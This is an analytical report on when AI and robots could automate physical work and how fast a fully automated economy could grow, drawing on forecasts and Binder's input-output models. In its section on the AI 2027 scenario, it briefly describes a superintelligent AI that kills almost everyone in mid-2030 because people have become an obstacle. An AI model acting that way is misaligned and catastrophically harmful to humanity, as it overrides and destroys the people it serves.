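Specialised automated laboratories and robots for prepared sites are arriving first and already exist in limited form. AI that can do most cognitive work will probably come before robots that can do most manual work, and a supply chain that needs no people would come last. Forecasters disagree mainly about how long the gaps between these stages will be. Some expect capable robots within a few years of general AI, while others expect the full change to take several decades. AI might also develop biological or molecular machines that make much of today's robotics unnecessary.

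### From AI-directed workers to nanotechnology

Writing for Forethought, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar described three stages. In the first, AI directs people's physical work, which they think could raise output about tenfold. People can only work so efficiently, so further growth would need a second stage, in which AI-directed robots do all the work in factories, including making more robots. The third stage is nanotechnology, in which extremely small machines build a wide range of objects. Small machines have more surface per gram, so they can take in material faster. Davidson and MacAskill call this stage atomically precise manufacturing in *When will AI transform the physical world?*

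The first two stages would overlap. Davidson and Hadshar expect people's share of physical work to shrink gradually, until people do only the jobs where they have a strong advantage over robots. Many early robots might be humanoids, because engineers designed most existing equipment for human bodies. Companies might also use the first capable robots mainly to make more robots, since that work would be so valuable.

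In 2026, the first stage, AI-directed labour, isn't clearly ahead of the second. Yazaki is still running trials of systems that track how its workers move, while UBTECH's humanoid robots already carry parts in a robot factory. AI-directed labour also depends on workers agreeing to it, so it may not come first even though it is technically the easiest stage.

### Why AI may automate cognitive work first

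Davidson and Hadshar give several reasons to expect cognitive work to be automated before physical work. The most important kind of cognitive work, AI research, covers a fairly narrow range of tasks, such as writing code and running experiments on a computer, while physical work ranges from wiring a car to lifting a patient out of bed. Office work also leaves documents, meeting notes and sometimes screen recordings that AI can learn from, whereas recordings of physical work are expensive to collect. Finally, AI can test software much faster than it can run trials on a robot, because robots wear out and break down.

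Machines took over many narrow physical jobs long ago, so this argument applies to the broad range of work that remains. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (Cotra and Lee), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, notes that engineers automated some physical tasks as early as the 1700s, just as computers mastered arithmetic and chess long before they could hold a conversation. She expects the harder physical tasks to become automatable at about the same time as one another, as coding and essay writing did, once developers train robots on a wide enough range of work.

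Cognitive automation is also improving faster than robotics. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years, and that AI algorithms double in efficiency at least once a year. Their doubling time for robot technology, one to four years, is little more than a guess. At these rates, chips and algorithms together would improve at least 64-fold over four years, and robots between 2-fold and 16-fold. The real gap may be smaller, because better algorithms also make robots more capable.

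A company that has trained a powerful AI system can soon run millions of copies, whereas a company with a perfect humanoid design would need years to make millions of robots. This difference widens the gap between the arrival of powerful AI and the widespread use of robots.

### What each technology still needs

The table lists six technologies roughly in order of difficulty. Most of the building times are rough estimates.

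| Technology | Missing software | Missing hardware | Time to build | What exists in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised automated laboratories | Reliable checks on results | Better handling of powders and pastes | Months to two years each | Laboratories that test liquids, powders and light patterns |
| AI-designed and printed parts | Simulations that predict real failures | Cheaper metal printing and automatic finishing | Days for a part, far longer to qualify it for aircraft | Small robots that agents designed and people built |
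| Robots for structured sites | Faster set-up for each new job | Little | About four months for a first workstation, one to two weeks for a copy | Warehouse picking and tablet inspection |
| General-purpose robots | Skills that carry over to new objects and places | Hands with touch, safe legs, durable joints | About three years to reach millions a year | Demonstrations of folding and tidying in unfamiliar homes |
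| Factories without people | Fault diagnosis and planning of changeovers | Robots that can repair machines and handle cables | One to two years each | A few plants that run unattended for days or weeks |
| A supply chain without people | Unwritten know-how from thousands of trades | Robots for mines, power lines and chip factories | Years at best, possibly decades | Nothing close |

Not all of the later technologies require the earlier ones. For example, automated laboratories could provide better magnets and batteries for robots, but companies can build robots without these improvements.

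The biggest gap is between the third and fourth rows. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) rated how far robots had come with particular tasks by February. Robots that pick up warehouse items of different weights and fragility were already in commercial use. Amazon's Vulcan arm does this at close to human speed and calls for a person when it can't handle an item. Robots had sorted packages on a conveyor in the laboratory, but they were still severely limited at connecting cables inside a computer case. Furniture assembly had barely begun. In the closest demonstration, a robot held one type of plank in position while a person drove all the screws.

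Rivière and Denain think the main obstacle is transfer, the ability to use a skill with new objects or in new places. Warehouse robots often don't need it, because the owner can arrange the building around them. A construction site changes every day, so a robot that has learned to work on one part of it may fail on the next. Transfer is still unreliable, but it has improved since February. Generalist's robots, for example, can learn a task from one demonstration.

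Some factories might run without people before general-purpose robots are ready to take over the remaining jobs. Engineers could instead redesign the product and the machinery until those jobs disappear. FANUC has taken this approach since 2001. It is slow because the work starts again with each new product, but using AI to do the engineering could make it much cheaper.

Redesign is harder across a whole supply chain. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who debated the question with Cotra, cites replacing cables on telephone poles and working in crawl spaces as examples. These jobs are scattered around the world, and a mine in Chile that needs a person for 1% of the work needs that person to be in Chile.

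Lee also doubts that AI would know enough. If everyone in the chip industry disappeared and left only the machines and textbooks, he thinks it could take decades to restart production, because workers know many settings and fixes that nobody has written down. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on much of this knowledge by then because doing so is profitable, and that more capable AI could work out the rest by trial and error.

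Production could grow enormously before this last stage. If people did only 1% of the work, the same number of workers could support a hundred times as much output, as long as there were enough materials and machines.

### Software first, robots a few years later

The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that robots would follow soon after AI had automated AI research. In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, part of *Situational Awareness*, he predicts that AI could match the best AI researchers by the end of 2027. Millions of copies could then make ten years of algorithmic progress in one year, and the resulting superintelligence could work on robotics. Aschenbrenner thinks software is the main thing holding robots back. He expects it to take a few years to solve the remaining learning problems, run real-world tests and make the first robots before robots can build factories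 themselves.

AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025, has the same order. In the ending where companies keep racing, AI becomes superintelligent in December 2027. It builds factories and solar panels across the prairies in 2030, then kills almost everyone in the middle of that year because people have become an obstacle to it. Its industry would then have to run without them, so the scenario puts about two and a half years between superintelligence and industry that can run without people.

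A gap this short is possible only if existing robot bodies are nearly good enough. General AI models can already control robot arms to some extent, which is some evidence that they are. But even expert teleoperators sometimes failed to fold a shirt with real arms, so there are limits to what better control can do. Lee adds that a robot isn't worth buying if its elbow motor wears out after a week.

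Superintelligent AI could design a better robot elbow, but someone would still have to build it and test it for wear. Suppose each redesign takes a year to build and test, robots need three redesigns, and factories then take three years to reach production in the millions. The total is six years, even if the design work takes no time. Overlapping the steps would shorten the total, and better simulations could make some redesigns unnecessary.

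Aschenbrenner's position would look much stronger if robots already on sale suddenly improved soon after AI took over most AI research. If AI research sped up greatly and the same robots still couldn't reliably screw in a light bulb, hardware would probably be the main problem.

### Robots that spread job by job

Many sceptics expect robots to spread gradually while AI is still improving. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* explains that they expect limited computing power to slow AI progress, and regulation and the time needed to build factories to slow automation. AI would get a little better and automate a little more of the economy, including chip factories, which would help to improve AI again. This process could take decades.

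The scenario *Android Dreams* describes a fictional robot maker that starts with narrow jobs such as folding hotel towels. Its robots improve from 80% to 95% of human speed, and people still rescue the ones that get stuck. Employers accept the slower speed and the need for help because the robots are cheap.

Past experience mostly supports the gradual view. Lee wrote about Starship's delivery robots, which carry lunches along pavements, and expected them to be everywhere soon. Six years later the company was far bigger, but its robots were still uncommon. Repairs, reliability and thin profits probably held them back, and Lee doesn't think a major breakthrough was missing. He expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a humanoid that can do everything a person can to 100 million or a billion affordable ones.

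Even widely used robots may depend on people in ways that aren't obvious. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) describes a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. Waymo's driverless taxis passed more than 7,000 dark traffic lights, but some taxis asked a person to confirm what to do. Staff couldn't answer quickly enough, and the waiting cars blocked intersections. Waymo then changed its software so that the cars could act more decisively in a power cut. Brooks argues that making a technology work at scale is orders of magnitude harder than satisfying the first few dozen customers.

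Launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket grew by 38% a year for eight years, which Brooks considers very fast for a complex technology. Shipments of humanoid robots are growing much faster, but from a tiny base.

These examples may be weak evidence about a world with millions of capable AI engineers, because human engineers had to solve every problem in them. The incentives would be different too. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, pointed out that automating a chip factory would be worth much more than delivering lunch. Lee wasn't sure, because he doubted that a shortage of workers limits chip production.

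Lee says he would change his mind if production of cheap, reliable humanoids grew rapidly, even if their hands were poor, because people could redesign other machines to have bigger knobs. He expects specialised robots to do 95% to 99% of many jobs, with people doing the rest. If robotics improved quickly but few companies bought humanoids, he would take that as a sign that people were still essential. Cotra would also count progress by specialised robots. She wants researchers to list every step in making chips and electricity, record which steps people still do, and repeat this over time.

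### A leap past conventional robots

Cotra also thinks AI might skip much of this. Superintelligent systems in a data centre could direct people and robots in biology laboratories, and eventually produce tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Such machines wouldn't need humanlike hands or millions of precision gearboxes. Davidson and Hadshar also mention that AI might develop advanced nanotechnology before an industrial explosion. Lee accepts that a very capable AI would probably find some way, but thinks a new kind of technology could take decades to develop.

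The main difficulty in leaping to new molecular machines is the need for experiments. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect AI to speed up research most in fields that can advance by reasoning or simulation, and less where experiments are slow or expensive. If computers could accurately predict how these machines behave, the leap might take only a few rounds of laboratory work. Otherwise, it would need many rounds in automated laboratories, and slow tests would delay it.

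Engineered bacteria already copy themselves and make drugs such as insulin, but not motors or chips. An engineered organism or molecular machine that built a working machine part would be strong evidence that this route is practical. Cotra finds it hard to put a very low probability on this route, but there is little basis for predicting when it would arrive.

### How the forecasts have changed

Most detailed forecasts cover only the software. In the scenario *AI 2027*, AI surpasses the best human coders in March 2027 and reaches superintelligence nine months later. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, later said the group already expected later dates than 2027 when it published the scenario. By January 2026, it expected autonomous coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction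 of humanity*.

The forecasts then moved earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI counts as an automated coder if a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) reports that three of the scenario's forecasters moved to later dates during 2025, and that two of them moved to earlier dates again in early 2026. Forecasts that shift by more than a year in each direction within about twelve months need wide error margins.

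*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimates that AI progress has gone 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. The scenario correctly predicted coding automation in early 2026, but incorrectly predicted that China would have merged its AI projects by the middle of the year. The update also gives a simple way to predict when an automated coder will arrive. Kokotajlo estimates that AI makes coders at AI companies twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed doubles every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speedup. The gain would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, and points to spring 2028. If AI makes coders only 1.2 times as fast today, the same method gives spring 2029.

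It is too early to check the industrial part of *AI 2027* against events. If it slipped in the same proportion as the software part has, the events it places in mid-2030 would happen between early 2031 and late 2032, but factories could easily fall further behind than software. In *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's next scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2030 unless the American and Chinese governments delay it. The group presents that scenario as a recommendation rather than a prediction.

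There are fewer forecasts for robots. In April 2026, Epoch launched a series of questions on Metaculus, a forecasting website, alongside its study of robot production. The table combines two questions posted by the forecaster exmateriae with two other Metaculus questions, *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer* and *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot capable of learning*.

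| Event | Forecast | Date of forecast | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| A general-purpose robot under $20,000 that learns new tasks from video, before 2030 | 74% | July 2026 | 112 |
| Robots on sale can build a personal computer on their own | August 2030 | June 2026 | 19 |
| A $500 billion project to expand robot manufacturing, before 2031 | 80% | December 2026 | 31 |
| General-purpose robots can build a small house on their own | August 2032 | December 2026 | 16 |

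The forecast for the cheap robot was only 45% in October 2025. Some humanoids already cost less than $20,000, so most of the remaining doubt is probably about learning from video. The two-year gap between the computer and the house looks short, because a house requires many trades on a site that keeps changing, while a computer has standard parts and fits on a table. But fewer than 20 people answered each of those questions, so a few new forecasts could move the dates a lot.

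Forecasts for home robots, by contrast, have fallen. In November 2024, forecasters on Metaculus' *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024) expected companies to sell 4.7 million humanoids for household tasks before 2031. By October 2025, their estimate was down to 3.47 million. Even that looks high compared with IDC's forecast of about 510,000 humanoids in 2030. If production grew steadily from this year's level to IDC's figure, the total for all uses would be only about 1.1 million by the end of 2030.

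Brooks predicts that the dexterity of deployed robots will still be "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036. He says his 2018 predictions held up well and were, if anything, slightly too optimistic. The new prediction will be hard to score, because a robot could do a great deal of factory work with hands much worse than a person's.

The widest disagreement is about the last row of the dependency table. Cotra thinks it more likely than not that within ten years AI will be able to maintain and expand its own supply chain without people. Lee's median estimate is about 50 years, with less than a 10% chance in the next 20 years and a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens. Cotra assumes large gains in general intelligence while companies automate physical work, and allows for a possible leap to biological machines. Lee expects the physical work to take much longer, even if AI has the necessary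 cognitive abilities within ten years.

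## How fast could machines that build machines multiply with today's technology?

If machines could already do every job, an economy that reinvested everything it made could double its output in about a year with today's production methods. Growth would be slower at first, because today's economy makes too few machines. Energy output would probably take four to five years to double the first time and about half as long the second time. These estimates come from models, since no economy has ever run without workers. The models assume full automation rather than predict it.

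### Two quick estimates

Epoch's range for robot production in 2030 assumed that people would build and run the factories. In their paper for Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar estimate how quickly the number of robots could double if robots did this work themselves. They assume today's physical technology and plenty of cheap AI to control the machines.

The paper's preferred estimate compares the value that factories add in a year with the value of the factories and their equipment. If a $1 billion factory adds $1 billion of value a year, and all of it takes the form of new factories and equipment, the stock of physical capital can double in a year. For US manufacturing in 2022, the paper gives $2.6 billion of value added and $5.4 billion of capital. Dividing the capital by the value added gives a doubling time of about two years.

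"Billion" must be a misprint for "trillion". The Economic Report of the President's *Gross domestic product (GDP) by industry* (2025) puts manufacturing value added in 2022 at $2,684.5 billion, and the US standards institute NIST (2024) gives $2.6 trillion. The capital figure also only makes sense in trillions. FRED's *Current-Cost Net Stock of Fixed Assets* values all private fixed assets other than housing at $33.7 trillion in 2022, and manufacturing could plausibly own a sixth of that. The misprint doesn't change the result, because both figures are off by the same factor.

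The two-year figure leaves out the time it takes to build a factory and the cost of replacing the workers, whose pay makes up very roughly half the cost of production. Davidson and Hadshar expect running factories day and night to more than make up for the labour costs. They also think AI control could make the same equipment two to four times as productive, which brings their estimate down to a year or less. Little evidence supports this productivity gain, and without it the estimate would stay closer to two years.

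Their other estimate starts from how long a robot takes to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night puts in three times the hours, and if AI controls it as well as the best workers control their own bodies, it might do twice as much per hour. It would then do $240,000 worth of work a year, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months. (Binder's figure of six weeks assumes a similar value of work but a $30,000 robot.)

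Robots couldn't double that quickly, because the price of a robot includes only a small charge for the factory that made it. Manufacturers may spread the cost of a factory over ten years of production. If the number of robots doubles every year, they have to recover the cost of new factories in one year, so the factory cost per robot is ten times as high.

Suppose $30,000 of the robot's $100,000 price pays for the factory. If the number of robots doubles every T years, each one costs $70,000 plus $30,000 × 10/T, and does $240,000 × T worth of work in that time. These amounts are equal when T is about 1.3 years. Even if the whole $100,000 paid for the factory, T would be only about two years.

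Davidson and Hadshar also estimate a doubling time of one to two years after allowing for the extra cost of building factories quickly. They then lower this to about a year or less, because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of the robot's price. They state their conclusion less precisely, as about a year in the main text and "a few years" in the appendix.

Both estimates involve adjustments by a factor of two or more, so their agreement isn't strong evidence. They also cover mainly factories, which depend on mines, power stations and roads that would have to grow too.

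### What every industry needs from every other

Binder's method covers the whole supply chain by using input-output tables, the official accounts of what each industry buys from every other industry. For example, the tables record the electricity, ore and machining that go into aluminium, and how much aluminium goes into aircraft. The economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output analysis in the 1930s. According to Binder, Leontief's 1945 projection of how much steel the United States would need in 1950 was right to within a couple of percentage points.

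Binder's series of posts, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, uses the American tables for 2017, the most recent detailed set, which cover 398 industries. Other official data provide the value of each industry's buildings and equipment and how fast they wear out. Binder adds about $7 trillion of public roads, water systems and power plants, because private industry can't run without them.

From these data, Binder calculates the maximum growth rate, the fastest rate at which an economy can expand if it reinvests all its output. An imaginary economy with only two industries is enough to show how this works:

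| | For each unit of machinery made per year | For each unit of materials made per year |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery used up | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Materials used up | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Machines that must be in place | 0.8 | 1.6 |

The machinery that gets used up includes spare parts and cutting tools. Installed machines last longer, but 6% wear out each year.

Suppose the economy makes 100 units of machinery a year. That uses 30 units of materials, and making materials also uses some materials. The economy therefore has to produce 37.5 units of materials, 30 for machinery and 7.5 for making materials.

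Making the machinery uses up 10 of the 100 units of machinery, and making the materials uses up another 3.75, which leaves 86.25 units to install as new machines. The economy already has 0.8 × 100 + 1.6 × 37.5 = 140 units in place. Of these, 8.4 wear out each year, so the economy gains 77.85 units, a growth rate of 77.85 / 140, or about 0.56 a year.

Because new machines immediately help to make more machines, growth compounds throughout the year, and output rises by about 75% rather than 56%. The doubling time is the natural logarithm of 2 (0.693) divided by the growth rate of 0.56 a year, or about 15 months. The same compounding would shorten Davidson and Hadshar's doubling time for manufacturing from two years to about 17 months, ignoring wear.

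For any number of industries, the balance is:

(I − A)x = (g + d)Bx

Here x is a list of each industry's output. A contains the inputs each industry uses up per unit of output, and B contains the capital it needs per unit of yearly output. The share of capital that wears out each year is d, and g is the growth rate. I is the identity matrix, which leaves x unchanged, so the left side is output minus the inputs used up in production. The right side is the capital needed to replace what wears out and to expand every industry at the rate g.

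A computer solves this by finding the largest eigenvalue of (I − A)⁻¹B, which equals 1/(g + d). In the example, this eigenvalue is 1.62, the same as 140 machines divided by the 86.25 available to install each year. Davidson and Hadshar also divided capital by output, but only for manufacturing, while this ratio covers the whole chain. Binder's full version also uses different rates of wear for equipment and buildings, since equipment typically loses 10% to 20% of its value a year and buildings only 2% to 4%.

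The solution also gives the mix of industries needed to grow this fast. In the example, the economy has to make eight units of machinery for every three of materials. With any other mix, one industry would have spare capacity while the other limited growth.

The supply chain slows growth considerably. If materials were free and took no machines to make, the machinery industry alone could double in under eight months. A robot's payback time is a misleading guide to growth because its price includes only a small yearly charge for the mines and steelworks that supply its materials.

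### Binder's growth rates

Binder calculates a maximum growth rate of 0.61 a year if labour is free and equipment runs as much as it does now. Binder then adds two industries to supply replacements for workers, one making robots and the other running data centres.

A $30,000 robot replaces about four full-time workers because it works day and night. An AI server costs about $425,000, including its share of the data centre, and replaces about 130 workers. This assumes that matching a human brain takes a million billion calculations a second, a rough figure whose plausible range spans four orders of magnitude. Including these costs lowers the growth rate only from 0.61 to 0.56, or to 0.33 if the costs are ten times as high.

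| How much the equipment runs | Growth rate per year | Doubling time | Doubling time with tenfold robot and computing costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| As much as now | 0.56 | 1.2 years | 2.1 years |
| At full capacity during existing shifts | 0.72 | 0.97 years | 1.7 years |
| Round the clock, with realistic downtime | 0.79 | 0.88 years | 1.5 years |
| Every hour of the week | 1.26 | 0.55 years | 1.0 year |

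Binder expects a robot economy to fall between the last two rows. Robots could change tools and do maintenance faster than human crews, but machines would still need to cool down and have worn parts replaced.

Running equipment for longer speeds up growth because the same output takes fewer machines. If every machine in the two-industry example produced 40% more a year, the economy would need 100 machines instead of 140, and the growth rate would rise from 0.56 to 0.80. Real industries differ widely in how many hours they could add. Construction equipment runs about 40 of the 168 hours in a week, while power companies' equipment already runs about 140. Machines that run longer may wear out sooner, but Binder finds this would lower the round-the-clock growth rate by only about 2.5 percentage points.

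Robots and computing cost so little in this model because the economy needs little of either compared with everything else. In the fastest-growing mix, robot manufacturing is 1.4% of output and data centres are 0.5%. A tenfold increase in these costs still adds five to eleven months to the doubling time in the table above, so Binder goes too far in the later essay by writing that it would not significantly affect growth. The economy would still grow far faster than any does today, but annual doubling depends on fairly cheap robots and on AI that doesn't need vastly more computing power than Binder assumes.

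The result doesn't seem to be unique to the United States. Binder used coarser data to repeat the free-labour calculation for 18 countries, but excluded Ireland and the United Kingdom because their figures looked unreliable. Growth rates for the rest averaged 0.54 a year, and ranged from 0.39 in Germany (doubling in 1.8 years) to 0.68 in France. He found no reliable data for China, which makes most of the world's humanoid robots.

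### Construction lags and saving

These growth rates assume that a new factory starts producing as soon as the economy has made its parts, but steel and machinery sit on a building site for months first. Such delays slow growth more in a fast-growing economy, because a machine ordered today has to serve the larger economy that will exist when it starts work.

In the two-industry example, suppose every machine takes half a year to come into use. The economy then has to order the machines it will need six months later, when it will be about a quarter larger. The growth rate falls from 0.56 to about 0.44 per year, and the doubling time rises from 15 to 19 months. The slowdown is limited because a slower-growing economy expands less during the six-month wait, so it needs to order fewer extra machines.

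*The AI Industrial Explosion* does the same calculation with separate lags for buildings and equipment. With round-the-clock operation, average lags of about a month for equipment and six months for buildings lower the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.66 per year. If buildings had a two-year lag and equipment had none, the rate would be 0.49, which still means doubling in 1.4 years.

The average lag is about half the construction time, because the last materials arrive just before the building is finished. A six-month lag therefore corresponds to a year of construction. Most factories take one to two years today, and Binder thinks robot crews working day and night could cut this to three to six months. With a six-month lag and higher costs for mining and energy, Binder gets a growth rate of 0.59 per year, or a doubling time of 1.2 years.

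Growth also depends on how much of the output people consume. If the economy in the example reinvested only half of the output that would build 77.85 additional machines, its growth rate would halve and its doubling time would rise to two and a half years. Binder estimates that a real automated economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months, about twice the doubling time for round-the-clock operation in the table. The goods and services going to people would double at the same rate.

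To estimate how much people would choose to save, economists often use a formula that sets the growth rate at (g − ρ)/η, where g is the maximum growth rate, ρ is the annual rate at which people discount the future, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Estimates of η range from about 1 to 2. If η is 2 and ρ is close to zero, people reinvest half their output and the economy grows at half its maximum rate. In Binder's illustration, this kind of saving reduces the growth rate from 0.59 to 0.32 per year, which gives a doubling time of 2.2 years.

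Competition between countries could push saving higher. If two countries start out equal and can both grow at up to 0.8 a year, a country that reinvests everything will produce about twice as much after two years as one that reinvests half. A government worried about its rival's army might therefore limit consumption. But voters might not accept this, and people who expected a catastrophe would have little reason to save. The saving rate can't be predicted from the tables, because it depends on politics as much as on production.

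### Getting there from today's economy

Today's economy has the wrong mix of industries for such growth. Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out buildings and equipment. The table compares some important industries' shares of output today with their shares in Binder's fastest-growing economy.

| Industry | Share today | Share at maximum growth |
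|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% |
| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% |
| Primary metals | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% |
| Motor vehicles | 1.8% | 6.2% |

A simple model of the transition has investors put a fraction f of national output, Y, into a fully automated sector every year. This sector reinvests everything it makes, so its capital after t years is:

K(t) = (fY/g)(e^(gt) − 1)

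If investors put 13% of output into the automated sector, roughly the share the United States now invests in physical capital, total output doubles in about five years. If they put in only 0.1%, it doubles in about twelve. The smaller investment is 1/130 as large, which leaves the automated sector about seven doublings behind, and each doubling takes about a year.

Binder's more detailed model divides the economy into 71 industries. A planner decides at each moment which of them to expand, without letting anyone's consumption fall below today's level. A mathematical result called the turnpike theorem shows that the quickest way to make a lot of any product, from houses to tanks, is to shift first to the mix of industries that grows fastest, then switch to that product near the end.

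The industries in this economy grow at such different rates that no single date marks its doubling. Machinery and metals double within months because they are so small today that a modest share of the country's resources can expand them greatly. Energy is the slowest of the important industries to grow, because it is already large and power stations need a lot of capital per unit of output. Since every other industry needs energy, Binder uses energy output as a measure of the economy's overall size.

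The first doubling is slow because the economy has to build up its machinery and metal industries before they can supply many new power stations. By the second doubling, those industries are much larger and the mix is close to the fastest-growing one. The next table shows how long the first doubling of energy output takes with round-the-clock operation:

| Maximum share of output invested | No construction lag | Half-year lag | One-year lag |
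|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 2.4 years | 4.1 years | 5.6 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 4.3 years | 5.8 years |
| 30% | 3.8 years | 5.3 years | 6.7 years |

With a half-year construction lag and half of output invested, energy output doubles in 4.3 years and doubles again 2.3 years later. Construction lags affect these times more than the investment rate does, at least when investment is above about half of output. Investing more than about 70% of output doesn't speed up growth, because the machinery and construction industries can't expand any faster. If equipment ran only as much as it does now, the first doubling would take 4.3 years even without a construction lag.

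Scrapping existing buildings and equipment wouldn't help much either. The United States has about $50 trillion of fixed assets, but people still need most of them, and much of the rest is housing and other property of little use for making machines. Even if nearly all the parts were reusable, scrapping them would save a few months at most.

In the round-the-clock scenario without lags, the number of robots passes 20 million after about four years and reaches the hundreds of millions by the eighth. The early growth roughly fits Epoch's estimate that factories could be making millions of humanoids a year three years after demand jumped. The two methods use different data, so their agreement is mildly reassuring. But Binder's transition model counts gearboxes as part of machinery in general, so it can't show whether a shortage of precision gearboxes would delay the robots.

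### What the calculation assumes

The transition model starts on the day machines can do every job in the production chain, which is its most important assumption. It also assumes that working robots are available for $30,000 and that investors know how to use them. Real investors would make mistakes, and the first robot-run building sites would probably be slow. But the economy would have had years to expand robot and chip production before the last job was automated, which would shorten the transition.

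In the basic model, every industry keeps using its 2017 methods, which engineers designed around human workers. Later in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder estimates that reorganising production for machines would roughly double the maximum growth rate. But growth could be slower than in the basic model, which leaves out jobs that resist automation and could miss a shortage of advanced chips.

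The model also assumes that doubling the inputs always doubles the output. That is reasonable for a second factory like the first, but less certain when machinery grows from 1% to 17% of the economy. Leontief's steel projection is good evidence that input-output tables can predict what a growing economy will need over five years. It is weaker evidence about an economy that doubles every year, because nobody has been able to test the tables on one.

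This growth estimate may be too high because the capital data record what buildings and equipment are worth now, after years of ageing. A ten-year-old press may be worth half the price of a new one and still stamp as many parts, so new factories could need more capital for the same output than the data imply. If they needed 50% more, the two-industry economy would take about two years to double instead of 15 months.

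None of these problems seems large enough to turn a doubling time of one or two years into several decades, as long as machines can do all the work. Similarly, in the growth models that the economists Trammell and Korinek review, fully automating production would dramatically raise the growth rate, even without automating research. Most economists expect AI to add at most a few percentage points to growth, which Binder argues amounts to predicting that full automation won't happen.

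The calculation can't show who is right about that. *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Grilo, 2026) objects that Binder's work establishes that an industrial explosion is possible but reveals very little about how likely it is. The date is just as uncertain. Annual doubling could be possible by the late 2030s or early 2040s on Cotra's forecast for a supply chain without people, but not until the 2070s or later on Lee's.

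## What could slow or stop this growth?

Poorer ores, scarce oil, chip shortages and permits would probably delay or slow an industrial explosion rather than prevent one. A bigger obstacle is that machines may not become able to do enough of the work, and most forecasts of modest growth assume that they won't. Lack of energy would eventually end growth on Earth, but output could double about eleven times first if people allowed it.

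Some obstacles delay growth, some lower its rate and some end it. An economy that doubled every year would be 1,024 times as large after ten years. If growth started three years late, the economy would be 128 times as large at that point and still doubling every year. If each doubling took two years, it would be 32 times as large. With annual doubling, a ceiling at ten times today's output would end growth after a little over three years.

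### Metals

Miners take the richest ore first, so a growing economy has to use poorer ore over time. The average copper ore contained about 2% copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5% today. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the world's stock of buildings and machines would take about that much copper again. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder estimates that ore grades would then fall to 0.37%, and that each tonne of copper would need 1.4 times as much mining equipment. In an economy five times today's size, copper would need twice as much equipment per tonne and nickel 2.5 times as much. Below a grade of about 0.1%, copper atoms sit inside the crystals of ordinary rock, and extracting them could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

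Until that point, poorer ore would barely slow growth, because mining is only about 1% of output, according to Binder. If copper and nickel mines needed two to three times as much equipment, and mines for iron and other ores 1.5 times as much, the maximum growth rate would fall from 0.79 to about 0.77 a year. Each doubling would take roughly a week longer. Manufacturers could also replace much of the copper with aluminium, which is far more abundant. A motor wound with aluminium is about 1.3 times as large for the same output, which is acceptable in a factory pump but awkward in a robot's elbow.

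Starting new mines may be harder than paying for them. According to the podcast The MOST Important Thing, miners can't quickly raise supply when prices rise because mines take so long to develop. In the main calculation, Binder assumes an average lag of six months for buildings and other structures, so mines that take longer could delay the first few doublings.

Dysprosium, which keeps strong magnets working at high temperatures, could be a more serious problem for robot motors. It occurs mixed with other rare earths, so miners have to dig up and process 50 to 100 times its weight in metals that few people want. Ordinary ferrite magnets are a poor substitute because they store about a tenth as much magnetic energy. An economy growing this fast could afford to throw the unwanted metals away. But a country without its own refineries would depend on China, which does about 90% of the world's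 rare-earth refining.

### Energy without cheap oil

Oil is the only resource that would run short. People have extracted about 1.6 trillion barrels, and about 1.5 trillion recoverable barrels remain. By Binder's estimate, doubling the stock of buildings and machines would take 700 billion to 1 trillion barrels, including the fuel burned in the process. Expanding it fivefold would take at least 2.5 trillion, far more than remains.

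Natural gas could support an economy eight to ten times today's size, and coal a much larger one. Companies can also turn both into liquid fuel. But burning coal on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate, so an economy that kept growing would probably have to run on electricity from other sources. These are Binder's growth rates with machinery running round the clock:

| Energy source | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
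|---|---|---|
| Fossil fuels at today's costs | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Fossil fuels, with oil and gas needing five times the equipment | 0.58 | 14 months |
| Nuclear power at 2030 costs | 0.50 | 17 months |
| Solar power with four hours of batteries, at 2030 costs | 0.45 | 18 months |

Giving up fossil fuels lowers the growth rate by over a third, but each doubling still takes less than two years. The solar figure is probably too optimistic for today's technology, because four hours of storage won't last through the night and Binder leaves out the extra power lines. Connecting new power stations may also be slow at first. *The MOST Important Thing* puts the wait for transformers and high-voltage cables at two to five years.

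### Can chip production keep up?

Making the most advanced chips takes extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints circuit patterns with light of a very short wavelength. One company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes all the machines that do this. A reader of Binder's first post on the subject argued that the difficulty of doubling such a complex industry every year could be the main obstacle to growth, if not at the first doubling then perhaps after the fourth, however much investors spent.

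Binder replied that chips are a small part of the equipment a growing economy needs, so the economy could make up for long waits by building extra chip factories in advance. He acknowledged that he hadn't studied the question in detail, and that a shortage within a broader industry might not show up in his tables.

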